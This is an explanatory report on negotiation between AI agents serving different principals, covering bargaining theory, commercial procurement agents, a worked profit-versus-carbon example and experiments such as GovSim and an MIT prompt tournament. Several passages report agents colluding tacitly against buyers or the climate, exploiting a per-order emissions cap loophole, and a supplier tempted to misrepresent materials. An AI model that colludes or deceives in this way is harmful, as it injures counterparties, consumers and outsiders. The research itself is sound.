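# Negotiation between competing AI agents with different objectives, and its systemic risks

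## How software agents negotiate, and what it means for their objectives to differ

In automated negotiation, software makes and answers offers on behalf of a person or firm. Computer scientists have worked on it for decades, mostly with programs that calculated with numbers, and companies now use it to buy supplies and settle the wording of contracts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have widened its range because programs built on them can negotiate any contract term in ordinary sentences.

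An *agent* is an AI system that acts for someone, here by making and accepting offers. The person or firm it acts for is its *principal*. Its *objective* is whatever its instructions or training direct it to achieve in the negotiation. Two negotiating agents usually serve different principals and pursue different objectives, and most of the difficulties arise from these differences.

### One price and the room around it

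A retailer wants to buy office chairs from a supplier. The supplier loses money on any chair it sells below $60, and the retailer would rather keep its old chairs than pay more than $100. These figures are their *reservation values*, the worst terms each would accept. The range between them is the *zone of possible agreement*. A sale at any price in this zone leaves the parties $40 a chair better off in total than no sale, and this gain is the *surplus*. At $80 each side gets $20 of it, while at $95 the supplier gets $35 and the retailer $5.

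A deal is *efficient* if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. When price is the only term, every price in the zone is efficient, because a dollar off the price just moves from one party to the other, and the only inefficient outcome is failing to agree. With a second term, a deal itself can be inefficient. Suppose the supplier is short of cash, so that being paid after 15 days instead of 60 is worth $4 a chair to it, while paying early costs the retailer only $1. A sale at $80 with payment after 60 days is then inefficient, because a sale at $78 with payment after 15 days would leave the retailer $1 better off and the supplier $2 better off. Efficiency in this sense covers only the parties, so an efficient deal can still carry an *externality*, which is harm to people outside the deal, for example if the chairs come from a factory that pollutes a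 river.

Many models of negotiation, and many negotiating programs, use alternating offers. The supplier names a price. The retailer either accepts, which ends the matter, or refuses and names a price of its own, and then the supplier has the same choice. This goes on until one side accepts, walks away or runs out of time. What gives both sides a reason to settle is the cost of delay. In the version that the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved in 1982, both sides know each other's reservation values, and every refusal shrinks the surplus to a fraction δ of its former size. Write x for the share of the surplus that a proposer can keep. A responder who refuses becomes the proposer one round later and then keeps x of a surplus worth only δ, so refusal is worth δx to that party. The proposer therefore offers exactly δx and keeps the rest. That makes x = 1 − δx, and so

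x = 1 / (1 + δ).

With δ at 0.9, the first proposer keeps about 53 percent. If the supplier opens, it asks for roughly $81.05 and the retailer accepts at once. As δ approaches 1, the advantage of opening disappears and the price approaches $80. The party that loses less by waiting usually gets more than half.

The mathematician John Nash had reached the same midpoint in 1950 without modelling any offers at all. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated bargaining as a game between two people in which both can gain, and built his answer on a few general assumptions. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' payoffs from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ their payoffs if they reach none. Among the deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal, the Nash bargaining solution is the one that maximises

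(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

It is the only rule that meets four conditions. The outcome is efficient. Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Rescaling one party's payoffs does not change the selected deal, and neither does removing deals that were not selected.

For the chairs, the product is (p − 60)(100 − p), which is largest at p = 80. If the retailer finds another seller offering the same chair at $90, its reservation value drops to $90, the product becomes (p − 60)(90 − p), and the solution falls to $75, even though the second seller never sells a chair. In this theory, a party's bargaining power comes largely from what it could do without the deal. People in laboratory experiments do not reliably settle on the formula's solution, so the formula is more useful as a benchmark than for predicting outcomes.

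Both results assume that nothing is secret, but real negotiators closely guard their reservation values. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, count private information among the causes of conflict between AI agents. It makes every demand a gamble. Say the supplier can make one final offer, and thinks the retailer's limit is equally likely to be $100 or $70. Asking for $70 earns $10 for certain. Asking for $100 earns $40 half the time, which is $20 on average. So the supplier asks for $100, and half the time it loses a sale that would have produced $10 of surplus. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller both hide what the good is worth to them, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee efficient trade. Hammond and colleagues point out that this kind of failure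 comes from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill, so more capable agents may not prevent it.

### From utility functions to prompts

The negotiating programs that came before language models took these quantities literally. From 2010 the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition set programs by different research teams against each other, at first in two-party negotiations over several issues with a short time limit. Each program received a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a score to every possible deal, and could not see its opponent's. A typical one adds up weighted scores:

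U = w₁ × (score for price) + w₂ × (score for payment date) + w₃ × (score for delivery),

with weights that sum to 1. In each round a typical entrant chose an offer, often by starting from deals with a score near 1 and lowering its target as time ran out. It guessed from the opponent's offers which issues mattered most to the other side, and it compared the latest offer with a threshold in order to accept or refuse. Later editions of the competition added costs of delay, negotiations among three parties and a simulated supply chain.

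A negotiating program can decide when to concede by arithmetic alone, using a rule the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930. Each side calculates what fraction of its gain it would give up by accepting the other's offer instead of its own. The side with the smaller fraction concedes, because it has more to lose from a breakdown. If the supplier asks for $95 and the retailer offers $75, the supplier would give up $20 of a $35 gain, or 57 percent, and the retailer $20 of a $25 gain, or 80 percent, so the supplier concedes. Two programs that keep applying the rule reach the deal with the largest Nash product, which here is a price of $80.

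The principal of such a program can read its objective in the code and check every acceptance against it. A language-model agent instead works from a *prompt*, a set of written instructions that might specify the product, the highest acceptable price and the tone. It writes its offers in prose, and unless the designer adds a separate check, no code calculates a utility or compares an offer with the limit. Writing in prose lets the agent suggest early payment when nobody listed payment as an issue, give reasons, or bluff.

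Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare specifying an AI system's goal with drafting a contract: no designer can foresee every case, so nobody can be sure what the finished system is optimising. They cite one set of experiments in which language models bargained roughly as Rubinstein's theory predicts, and another that found large disparities between agents in the deals they obtained. Those findings date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well do better, but the disparities are a reason not to treat AI negotiators as if they were all alike.

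In the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Walmart now using AI for some vendor deals*, from May 2023, Mary Lacity of the University of Arkansas contrasted ChatGPT, whose outputs she called unpredictable, with Pactum's negotiating software, which would generate only options the buyer had declared acceptable.

### Interest, objective and disposition

The phrase "want different things" is therefore ambiguous when applied to two agents. Their principals may have different interests, or their written objectives may differ even when their principals' interests do not. The underlying models may also differ in *disposition*, a tendency that a model acquires in training and shows whatever its instructions, such as a readiness to compromise.

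In the chair example, the retailer's main interest is having the chairs by 1 September, when it opens a new shop. The employee who sets up its agent writes the objective as getting the lowest possible price and never paying more than $100. Training has also given the underlying model a tendency to split the difference. The supplier's agent opens at $120 and the retailer's at $70, and they agree on $95. The supplier's agent then offers $3 off in return for delivery "when stock permits", and the retailer's agent accepts.

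The final price of $92 is within the instructions, but the supplier would have sold for not much over $60. The supplier opened high, and the habit of splitting the difference then cost the retailer most of the surplus. A tougher model would have got a better price, but the chairs would still have arrived late, in October, because nobody wrote the date into the objective. With a better prompt, they would have arrived on time at a price of $95.

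Some evidence supports treating disposition as a separate factor. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), who had groups of agents play a repeated game in which each does best by being selfish but all do better if they cooperate. Each group ran on one model, and over several generations new agents could inherit the strategies of successful ones. The groups running on Anthropic's Claude cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 started at around 70 percent and declined, and Google's Gemini often fell below 60 percent. The ranking is of little use today because these models are long out of date and the game is not a negotiation, but models of similar ability did behave differently in the same game. Hammond and colleagues also suspect that models pick up human habits from the text they train on. One habit that would matter in negotiation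 is the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which keeps human negotiators from finding trades like the early payment above.

A principal may deliberately give its agent an objective that differs from its own interest. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that a principal can gain by sending a delegate with different incentives from its own, and later work often suggests that the delegate should be less desperate to agree. Human delegates bring their own preferences, whereas a designer can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. The retailer could tell its agent that the limit is $80 instead of $100. If the supplier's agent has the true floor of $60, the Nash solution drops from $80 to $70 and the retailer is $10 better off. But the supplier can reason the same way and give its own agent a floor of $90. The agents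 then have no zone of possible agreement, and the two sides lose the $40 a chair they could have shared, even though both agents worked as designed. Hadfield and Koh call this danger a race to the bottom. They offer it as a possibility and report no case of it, though the arithmetic requires no unusual assumptions.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A missed sale is a failure between two parties, but larger groups of agents can fail in more ways, including by agreeing when they should not. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or opposed, and by whether the agents are supposed to cooperate or compete.

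*Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective, meaning that they succeed or fail as a team. Agents that each seek the same prize for themselves do not meet this definition. Hammond and colleagues tested two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, that shared the objective of letting an ambulance through. They gave one copy extra training on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. Lacking a common rule, the two copies failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training.

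*Conflict* covers agents whose objectives differ but overlap, which describes nearly all commerce. The authors use the word for any inefficient outcome in such a setting, so it requires no hostility. The agents with the $80 limit and the $90 floor are in conflict in this sense. Two agents are also in conflict if they politely agree on $80 with late payment when $78 with early payment would suit both better. Making every agent perfectly faithful to its principal does not eliminate conflict, because the principals' own interests diverge.

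*Collusion* occurs when agents that are supposed to compete cooperate at someone else's expense. If the agents of two chair suppliers reach an understanding on what to charge the retailer, both suppliers may gain while the retailer pays more. *Tacit collusion*, in which rivals hold prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, does not require them to communicate. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and others in which adoption raised margins by 28 percent in local markets with two competitors, and they take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted towards collusion. Those algorithms did not negotiate, and agents that can exchange messages have more ways to collude.

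General progress in AI should reduce miscoordination, since more capable agents communicate better and predict each other better. It probably won't help with conflict and collusion, because agents that pursue their own objectives more competently can make the outcome worse.

Behind these failures Hammond and colleagues see seven risk factors, conditions that can do damage more or less regardless of what the agents want:

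- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, such as their own reservation values.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who deals with whom, alters the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and people's choices about which agents to keep using, favour undesirable behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another in feedback loops that are hard to predict.
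- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss joint gains, and agents that can may use the power for threats.
- Emergent agency: a group develops goals or capabilities that none of its members has alone.
- Multi-agent security: dealings among agents open new routes for attackers.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, has since adopted the same three failures and seven factors for its category of multi-agent risks. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents this scheme alongside one by Cemri and colleagues, who annotated more than 1,600 records of multi-agent systems in operation and derived fourteen kinds of failure. They group these by whether the fault lay in the design of the system, in misalignment between its agents, or in checking and finishing the task. This grouping suits an engineer who controls every agent and wants to repair the system.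 Where the agents answer to different owners, there may be no such engineer, and a scheme based on objectives is more useful.

*Systemic risk* is the risk that failures spread or coincide so that a whole market or network fails. Failures spread when, for example, a supplier's agent promises chairs that the supplier cannot deliver, and the retailer then breaks its promises to customers who have made commitments of their own. Failures can also coincide without any contact between the agents. If thousands of firms use agents built on the same model, and it accepts a certain bad clause too readily, thousands of firms will sign that clause. Hammond and colleagues think it likely that many agents will run on a small number of similar models. They also note that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally, so a good record in single negotiations is weak evidence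 about the whole market.

### Negotiating agents in commercial use

Businesses first automated the negotiations that their own buyers had no time for. Fortune (2021) described Pactum's software as meant for the "long tail" of suppliers, whose contracts are each too small to get much attention, and named Walmart as a customer. By April 2023 Walmart, which was using the software to negotiate with human sellers, claimed deals with about 68 percent of the suppliers it had approached and average savings of 3 percent, according to Lidovky.cz's *Umělá inteligence nahrazuje už i nákupčí. S revolucí začal řetězec Walmart*, a Czech report based on Bloomberg's.

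The newest figures come from the vendor itself. Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* lists more than 50 large companies with $55 billion of spending covered by the software, over 2,500 negotiations at Honeywell alone, and typical cost reductions of 1 to 7 percent. These savings measure the buyer's gain and don't show whether the deals created surplus or took it from suppliers.

Companies differ in how much they delegate to software. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that Walmart's software settles replenishment terms for some low-margin goods without human approval, whereas a person approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk. The chipmaker AMD uses a tool from Luminance that marks up confidentiality agreements autonomously.

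These accounts all describe automation on one side, and none mentions a counterparty using its own agent. Consumers are starting to use agents too. Tabassum and Brown reported for Reuters in October 2026, in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, that Walmart was opening its systems to shoppers' AI assistants, which can search for products and complete purchases. The announced functions do not include haggling. Evidence on bargaining between agents still comes mainly from experiments.

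## A worked negotiation between a profit-seeking supplier and a carbon-counting buyer

In this invented example, a grocer wants a batch of plastic crates that are worth $100,000 to it. The supplier can make them from conventional plastic, which costs it $60,000 and emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or from recycled plastic, which costs $72,000 and emits 40 tonnes. The supplier's agent seeks only profit. The buyer's agent also seeks profit, but it is instructed to count each tonne as a $300 cost, whether or not the grocer ever pays that money.

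For conventional crates, this carbon charge is $30,000, so the buyer's agent will pay at most $70,000. For recycled crates, the charge is $12,000 and the limit is $88,000.

| | Conventional | Recycled |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's cost | $60,000 | $72,000 |
| Buyer's limit after the carbon charge | $70,000 | $88,000 |
| Surplus | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| Price that splits the surplus evenly | $65,000 | $80,000 |

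### The wrong material at a good price

If the agents split the surplus evenly, each side gains $8,000 from recycled crates and $5,000 from conventional ones. They can still miss the better deal. If the purchase order specifies conventional plastic, they haggle between $60,000 and $70,000, settle near the middle, and lose the extra $6,000 of surplus that recycled crates would have produced. A buyer's agent that compares offers by price alone would also turn down recycled crates at $80,000, because they cost $15,000 more than conventional ones at $65,000.

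Recycled plastic is the efficient choice only because the carbon charge is high enough. It costs $12,000 more and avoids 60 tonnes, which is $200 for each tonne avoided. With a charge of c dollars a tonne, the surplus in thousands of dollars is

conventional: 40 − 0.1c

recycled: 28 − 0.04c

and the two are equal when c = 200. Below that figure conventional crates are efficient, even for a buyer that cares about carbon. Above $400 they leave no surplus at all, so an agent that never raises the question of material will walk away although a good deal exists.

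Language models may be poor at finding such deals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, a study from the software company Salesforce, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had agents bargain over several attributes at once. Agents that received information about the other side's preferences took it in early and accurately, but they didn't reliably use it to trade something minor for something they valued highly. The opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the parties' priorities did. The researchers then required agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession before making an offer. Single turns looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. If the agents negotiating the crate order behaved the same way, the contract would probably specify whichever material was in the opening offer.

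### A charge or a cap

The grocer could instead write its carbon goal as a limit, telling its agent to maximise profit but never buy an order that emits more than 50 tonnes. This rules out conventional crates. Recycled crates emit 40 tonnes, which is within the limit and no longer reduces what the agent will pay, so its maximum price goes back up to $100,000. The price range becomes $72,000 to $100,000, and an even split gives $86,000. The grocer pays $6,000 more for the same crates.

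| Buyer's objective | Crates | Even-split price | Supplier's profit | Buyer's cash profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Conventional | $80,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | 100 t |
| Profit less $300 a tonne | Recycled | $80,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | 40 t |
| Profit, with a cap of 50 t | Recycled | $86,000 | $14,000 | $14,000 | 40 t |

Under the charge, the grocer makes as much cash as it would if it ignored carbon, and the supplier bears the entire extra cost of the recycled plastic. The exact match is a coincidence of these figures, but a charge tends to help the buyer because it lowers the most its agent will pay. This strengthens the agent's bargaining position, as the false $80 limit did for the retailer buying chairs. Under the cap, each side bears half of the extra cost.

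The charge and the cap also lead to different deals when options or prices change. Say the supplier introduces a third plastic that costs $76,000 and emits only 10 tonnes. With the charge, this is the best deal available, with a surplus of $21,000. With the cap, the agents ignore it, because recycled plastic already passes and costs less. If instead there is no third plastic but the cost of conventional plastic falls to $50,000, conventional crates have a surplus of $20,000 under the charge, against $16,000 for recycled ones. Emissions then return to 100 tonnes, whereas the cap would still exclude conventional crates.

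A cap on each order has a loophole, though. Two half-sized orders of conventional crates emit 50 tonnes each, and both pass. A profit-seeking agent could find this loophole without intending to cheat. A firm with a legal limit on its emissions probably needs a cap on its yearly total, whereas a charge works better for a firm that pays for each tonne.

### When neither agent counts carbon

If the buyer's agent also seeks only profit, the agents agree on conventional crates at $80,000, because conventional crates have a surplus of $40,000 and recycled ones $28,000. The deal is efficient, but its 100 tonnes of emissions are an externality.

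If each tonne does $300 of damage, the deal harms outsiders by $30,000. Switching to recycled plastic would reduce that harm by $18,000 and cost the parties $12,000. Better negotiators would not switch, because this deal is already the best one for their principals. The price would not reveal the problem either, because the carbon-counting buyer pays the same $80,000 for recycled crates. If the supplier had to pay a tax of $300 a tonne, its costs would be $90,000 for conventional crates and $84,000 for recycled ones, and two agents that cared only about profit would choose recycled.

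A buyer that pays for lower emissions can change a supplier's conduct without a tax, provided it can check what it gets. *InvestESG* (2024) simulated companies that choose how much to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors that choose among the companies. Both were programs that learned by trial and error. With enough investors who valued environmental performance, the companies had a selfish reason to spend, because spending attracted capital. Cooperation became much harder once companies could attract the same investors without cutting emissions. The crate supplier has a similar temptation, because it would save $12,000 by taking $80,000 for recycled crates and shipping conventional ones.

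### Two fair prices and no deal

When the buyer's agent applies the $300 charge, the two agents can agree to use recycled plastic and split the gains evenly, yet still disagree on the price. The buyer's agent insists on $80,000, which leaves each side with $8,000 after the carbon charge. The supplier's agent counts only money. By that measure, a price of $80,000 gives the grocer $20,000 and the supplier $8,000, and the supplier is paying for the grocer's environmental policy. So the supplier's agent insists on $86,000, which leaves each side with $14,000 in cash.

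Both prices lie between $72,000 and $88,000, so either would suit both parties better than no deal. If neither agent concedes, the parties lose the full $16,000.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *normative disagreement* for a difference over which principle should select one mutually beneficial outcome from several. Its simplest example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people choose a concert separately and get nothing unless they choose the same one. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. A utilitarian, who maximises the total, recommends Bach. An egalitarian, who maximises the smaller payoff, recommends Stravinsky. Someone who maximises the Nash product, which is the two payoffs multiplied together, recommends a coin toss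 that both can see, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three principles are respectable, but if one player is a utilitarian and the other an egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing.

The agents disagree over the crates because they differ on which costs should be counted, and this is enough to stop the sale. They agree on the rule for dividing the surplus. With only the price left to settle, the egalitarian and Nash rules both recommend an equal split, and a utilitarian has no preference.

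To see how such differences affect cooperation, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of simple agents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), then had them play with partners they had not trained with. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, new partners still cooperated. In games like the concert problem, new partners did slightly worse if they had trained towards the same definition of a good outcome, and much worse if their definitions differed.

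In one of the games, players move around a grid collecting coins, some of which they can only take together. A result scores 1 if it is optimal by at least one of the principles in use, and a complete breakdown scores 0. Two agents trained to maximise the total payoff scored 0.82. When the second agent was also trained to avoid inequality, the score fell to 0.12. When the players swapped principles, the score was 0.92, so this mismatch did serious damage in only one of the two arrangements.

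### Remedies and their price

Stastny and colleagues propose a remedy called a *norm-adaptive* agent, which has a list of acceptable principles instead of just one. If its partner appears to be following a different principle on the list, the agent picks again. It punishes the partner only for conduct that fits none of the principles. In the coin game, making the second agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69.

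But flexible agents are easy to exploit. A buyer's agent that considers both $80,000 and $86,000 fair will pay $86,000 to any supplier's agent that accepts only that price as fair. The researchers consider this trade-off fundamental, and their proof covers cases where the agents can communicate. They assumed that each agent knows the other's payoffs, which is rarely true in purchasing.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses why a capable agent would refuse an offer that is better than nothing. The essay is mainly about very advanced AI systems whose failures to agree could lead to war, but its explanation also applies to a negotiation over crates. Other agents can exploit an agent that accepts any offer above its limit, so a commitment to refuse unfair offers can be useful. An agent could acquire this commitment through competitive training,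 by imitating people, or because its overseers want it.

People disagree about what is fair. The essay cites research on the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42 to 48 percent of the sum, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. Agents from separate developers might differ similarly.

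More intelligent agents would not necessarily resolve this dispute. Settling at $83,000, halfway between the two demands, relies on a third principle, and agents that expect to split the difference have a reason to make more extreme claims. Any choice of principle also determines how the disputed $6,000 is divided, so the agents would be having the same argument in more abstract terms. The essay calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". It says that sufficiently reasonable agents might deliberate and find a principle both can accept, but that there is no guarantee training will produce such agents.

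For this reason the Center on Long-Term Risk would rather have developers act before their systems meet. Developers could agree on a common welfare function or common instructions for bargaining, let their systems play against each other in tournaments before release, or promote one conspicuous solution that everybody expects the others to choose. Any common standard will favour somebody, but developers who can't yet tell whom it will favour should find it easier to agree on one. However, the same training procedure can produce two systems with incompatible rules because of random differences at the start. If every new system must pass a test against the existing ones, the first developer effectively sets the standard, which could encourage a race to release. Competition law may also restrict what developers can agree on.

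The same reasoning suggests that the grocer and its supplier should decide whether carbon counts in the split when they sign a framework contract, before they know the figures for any order. They also have options missing from the essay's worst cases, such as calling in a human manager, finding another supplier, or trying again the next day.

### Experiments with shared resources

Few experiments have a profit-seeking agent negotiate with one that has an environmental goal. A more common design gives all the agents the same instructions and a resource they can exhaust.

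The best-known example is GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues built to test language models in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. In another version, the agents own factories on a shared river, and every pallet of goods they produce pollutes 1 percent of the water. The instructions contain no hint that the agents should be greedy or generous.

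Most of the fifteen models tested ruined the resource within a few months. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept it going for the full twelve months in 53.3 percent of runs. Without discussions, agents using the better models overused the resource by 22 percent more. When the researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. This suggests that many of the failures came from poor foresight rather than greed.

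One variation resembles a conflict between profit and sustainability. After four GPT-4o agents had spent three months together, a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others. The survival rate dropped from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, and the average gain per agent fell by almost half. In at least one run, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to take less. Each condition had fifteen runs, so survival fell by only three runs. That is weak evidence by itself, but inequality between agents also rose sharply.

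These models are now more than two years old. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where agents can also write laws. An agent proposes a law as a short computer program, software checks it, and the group votes. Approved laws are binding and can limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Every agent needs seven units of fish a round to stay in the game.

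When there was enough fish for all, communities survived twelve rounds without starvation in 52.5 percent of runs without laws and 75 percent with them. This difference may be due to chance, since it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five, laws made almost no difference, with survival rates of 0 percent without them and 2.5 percent with them.

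The votes under scarcity resemble the quarrel over the crates, because the agents could see what would save the group but could not agree on who should bear the loss. They often proposed expelling a member and nearly always voted the proposal down. To find out why, Rehm held one such law fixed and changed how the ballot presented it. The law passed 8 percent of the time when a preview named the agent to be expelled, and 55 percent when the removal lay in the future. Two separate changes each raised survival under scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. When the agents could reason at length before proposing laws and voting, they passed more expulsions, and all eleven successful runs involved removing members. When the community instead started with a treasury of 100 units, the agents shared out the money, and in ten of the eleven successful runs nobody had to leave.

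Newer models are evidently better at such tasks, but stronger reasoning does not reliably prevent failure. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which capable models failed to cooperate even when coordination required no sacrifice. Instructing agents to be generous can also make outcomes worse. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and evenly mixed groups of agents. Smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, while altruistic groups sometimes took too little and starved.

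*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all agents in GovSim have the same role and the same rights to the resource. This further limits GovSim as a model of buying and selling, because a supplier and a buyer have different roles and either can refuse to deal.

### Experiments with profit and climate

The study closest to the crate order is *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), which adapts an exercise from negotiation courses. Six parties discuss a large project such as an airport. A developer wants a return on its investment, while others want environmental protection, a share of the benefits or no disruption to their own operations. The parties negotiate five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party scores the deals secretly and has a minimum score it will accept. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimums of at least five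 parties, including the developer and the project's funder, and about 55 of the 720 deals do.

GPT-4, the strongest model tested, reached such a deal in 81 percent of games with the best set of prompts, but only 33 percent of games ended with a deal that met all six minimums. So in about half the games, the deal left one party below its minimum. Under the rules, this party could be the environmentalists but never the developer. The GPT-4 agents argued for or against strong environmental protection in line with their assigned scores, which indicates that they followed their objectives and not just a general sympathy for the environment.

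Later experiments give reason to doubt that agents always do so. In *Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026), a workshop paper, language models played the companies and investors in the InvestESG simulation for ten rounds, each representing a decade. Companies run by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, spent much more on reducing climate risk than agents trained purely for profit, and more than a single planner maximising the profit of the whole system. A table of costs and benefits reduced the spending, as did neutral wording that left out the climate, but neither eliminated the excess. The paper compares this with human generosity, though its human evidence is three people playing the game once.

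When the companies could negotiate with one another, their coordination sometimes resembled collusion, and they spent less on the climate. In GovSim, by contrast, communication reduced overuse. The difference may be that the fishing agents all depended on the lake they were discussing, whereas companies can save money together at everyone else's expense.

A written persona can override a financial incentive. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, assigned four agents the roles of an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and gave them 53 policy scenarios. In 12 of these, the payoffs favoured pollution. Agents that received a description of their role's character and motives almost never reached the polluting outcome, even when they also had the full table of payoffs. With only the role's title and the table, two versions of the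 Qwen model reached that outcome 65 to 90 percent of the time, whereas the Llama and Mistral models never did. All four models were small, and each agent made a single choice with no bargaining.

Telling the crate supplier's agent "you are a profit-seeking manufacturer" therefore does not ensure that it will seek profit. It might agree to recycled plastic at a price that barely covers the cost. A simulation of the negotiation that used such prompts could make the conflict between profit and carbon look milder than it is.

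*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) turned position papers from a role-play of climate talks into games in which countries make binding commitments two at a time. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026), simulated countries choose their climate policies every year from 2016 to 2085, with a separate stage for reaching agreements. Both simulate conflict between countries that each have several concerns, rather than between one side that wants money and another that wants lower emissions.

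Supply-chain experiments, by contrast, usually leave out sustainability. The companies in *Market-Bench* (2026) compete for scarce supplies and then for customers, with instructions to maximise profit and avoid bankruptcy. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had a buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity and a payment when only the buyer knew the demand for the goods. Over 9,840 negotiations, the agents reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible surplus before any allowance for delay. They took about three rounds, where theory predicts little more than one, and lost between 21 and 34 percent of the surplus to the delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost them money in 19.2 percent of cases, compared with at most 0.6 percent for the stronger ones. The same experiment would test the crate order almost directly if it added a carbon charge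 to the buyer's payoff and a choice of materials.

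## The MIT tournament of agents written by rival designers

In most experiments on bargaining agents, the same researchers write the instructions for both sides, whereas in commerce each agent's instructions come from someone trying to get the better deal. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied the commercial situation through an open tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The 278 entrants each wrote prompts for a negotiating agent, and the agents bargained with one another 180,098 times. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's journal publication, the entrants came from more than 40 countries. Nearly a third had considerable or extensive negotiating experience, and about a fifth had no background in computer science.

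The researchers took the idea from Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who around 1980 invited experts to submit strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by being selfish, but both do better if they cooperate than if both are selfish.

### How an agent was built and scored

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers first told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behaviour from the advice that followed. They then added the agent's role, the facts of the case and the entrant's text. Entrants had to write one prompt that would work in any role, because they didn't know the final cases in advance.

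In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table, and entrants revised their prompts after seeing how their agents had done. The 197 finalists then negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. In each of these three scenarios, every agent negotiated with every other agent once in each role, for 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per scenario.

In the chair negotiation, the agents bargained only over price. The seller could return the chair to a shop for $40 and the buyer could get a similar one for $120, so a deal created $80 of surplus. An agent scored the difference between the price and its own fallback, or nothing if the talks failed. In the two contract negotiations, several issues mattered more to one side than to the other, so agents could trade concessions. Each side could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if there was no deal.

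The organisers also scored the total value the two sides created in the contract cases, the number of messages, and the impression an agent left on its counterpart. To measure that impression, they had AI agents answer a questionnaire about fairness, the relationship and satisfaction with the result, which psychologists use with human negotiators. When the researchers had an AI agent fill it in from the viewpoint of real people, using 228 transcripts, its ratings correlated fairly well with the people's own (r = 0.58).

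### What warmth and dominance did

To compare bargaining styles, the researchers had a larger model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (friendliness and empathy with the other side's needs) and *dominance* (assertiveness in pressing one's own needs). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts and largely agreed with the model's scores.

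Multiplying the study's regression coefficients by 50 gives the expected difference between two agents that are 50 points apart on a scale:

| | Used table | Chair | Employment | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deal rate | 75% | 68% | 69% | 63% |
| Range across agents | 9–96% | 40–86% | 44–84% | 39–87% |
| Average score | $37 | $28 | 1,634 points | 1,900 points |
| 50 points more warmth, all negotiations | +$6 | +$3 | +112 points | +226 points |
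| 50 points more warmth, deals only | −$6 | no clear effect | −33 points | −90 points |
| 50 points more dominance, all negotiations | no clear effect | +$3 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| 50 points more dominance, deals only | no clear effect | +$4 | +28 points | no clear effect |

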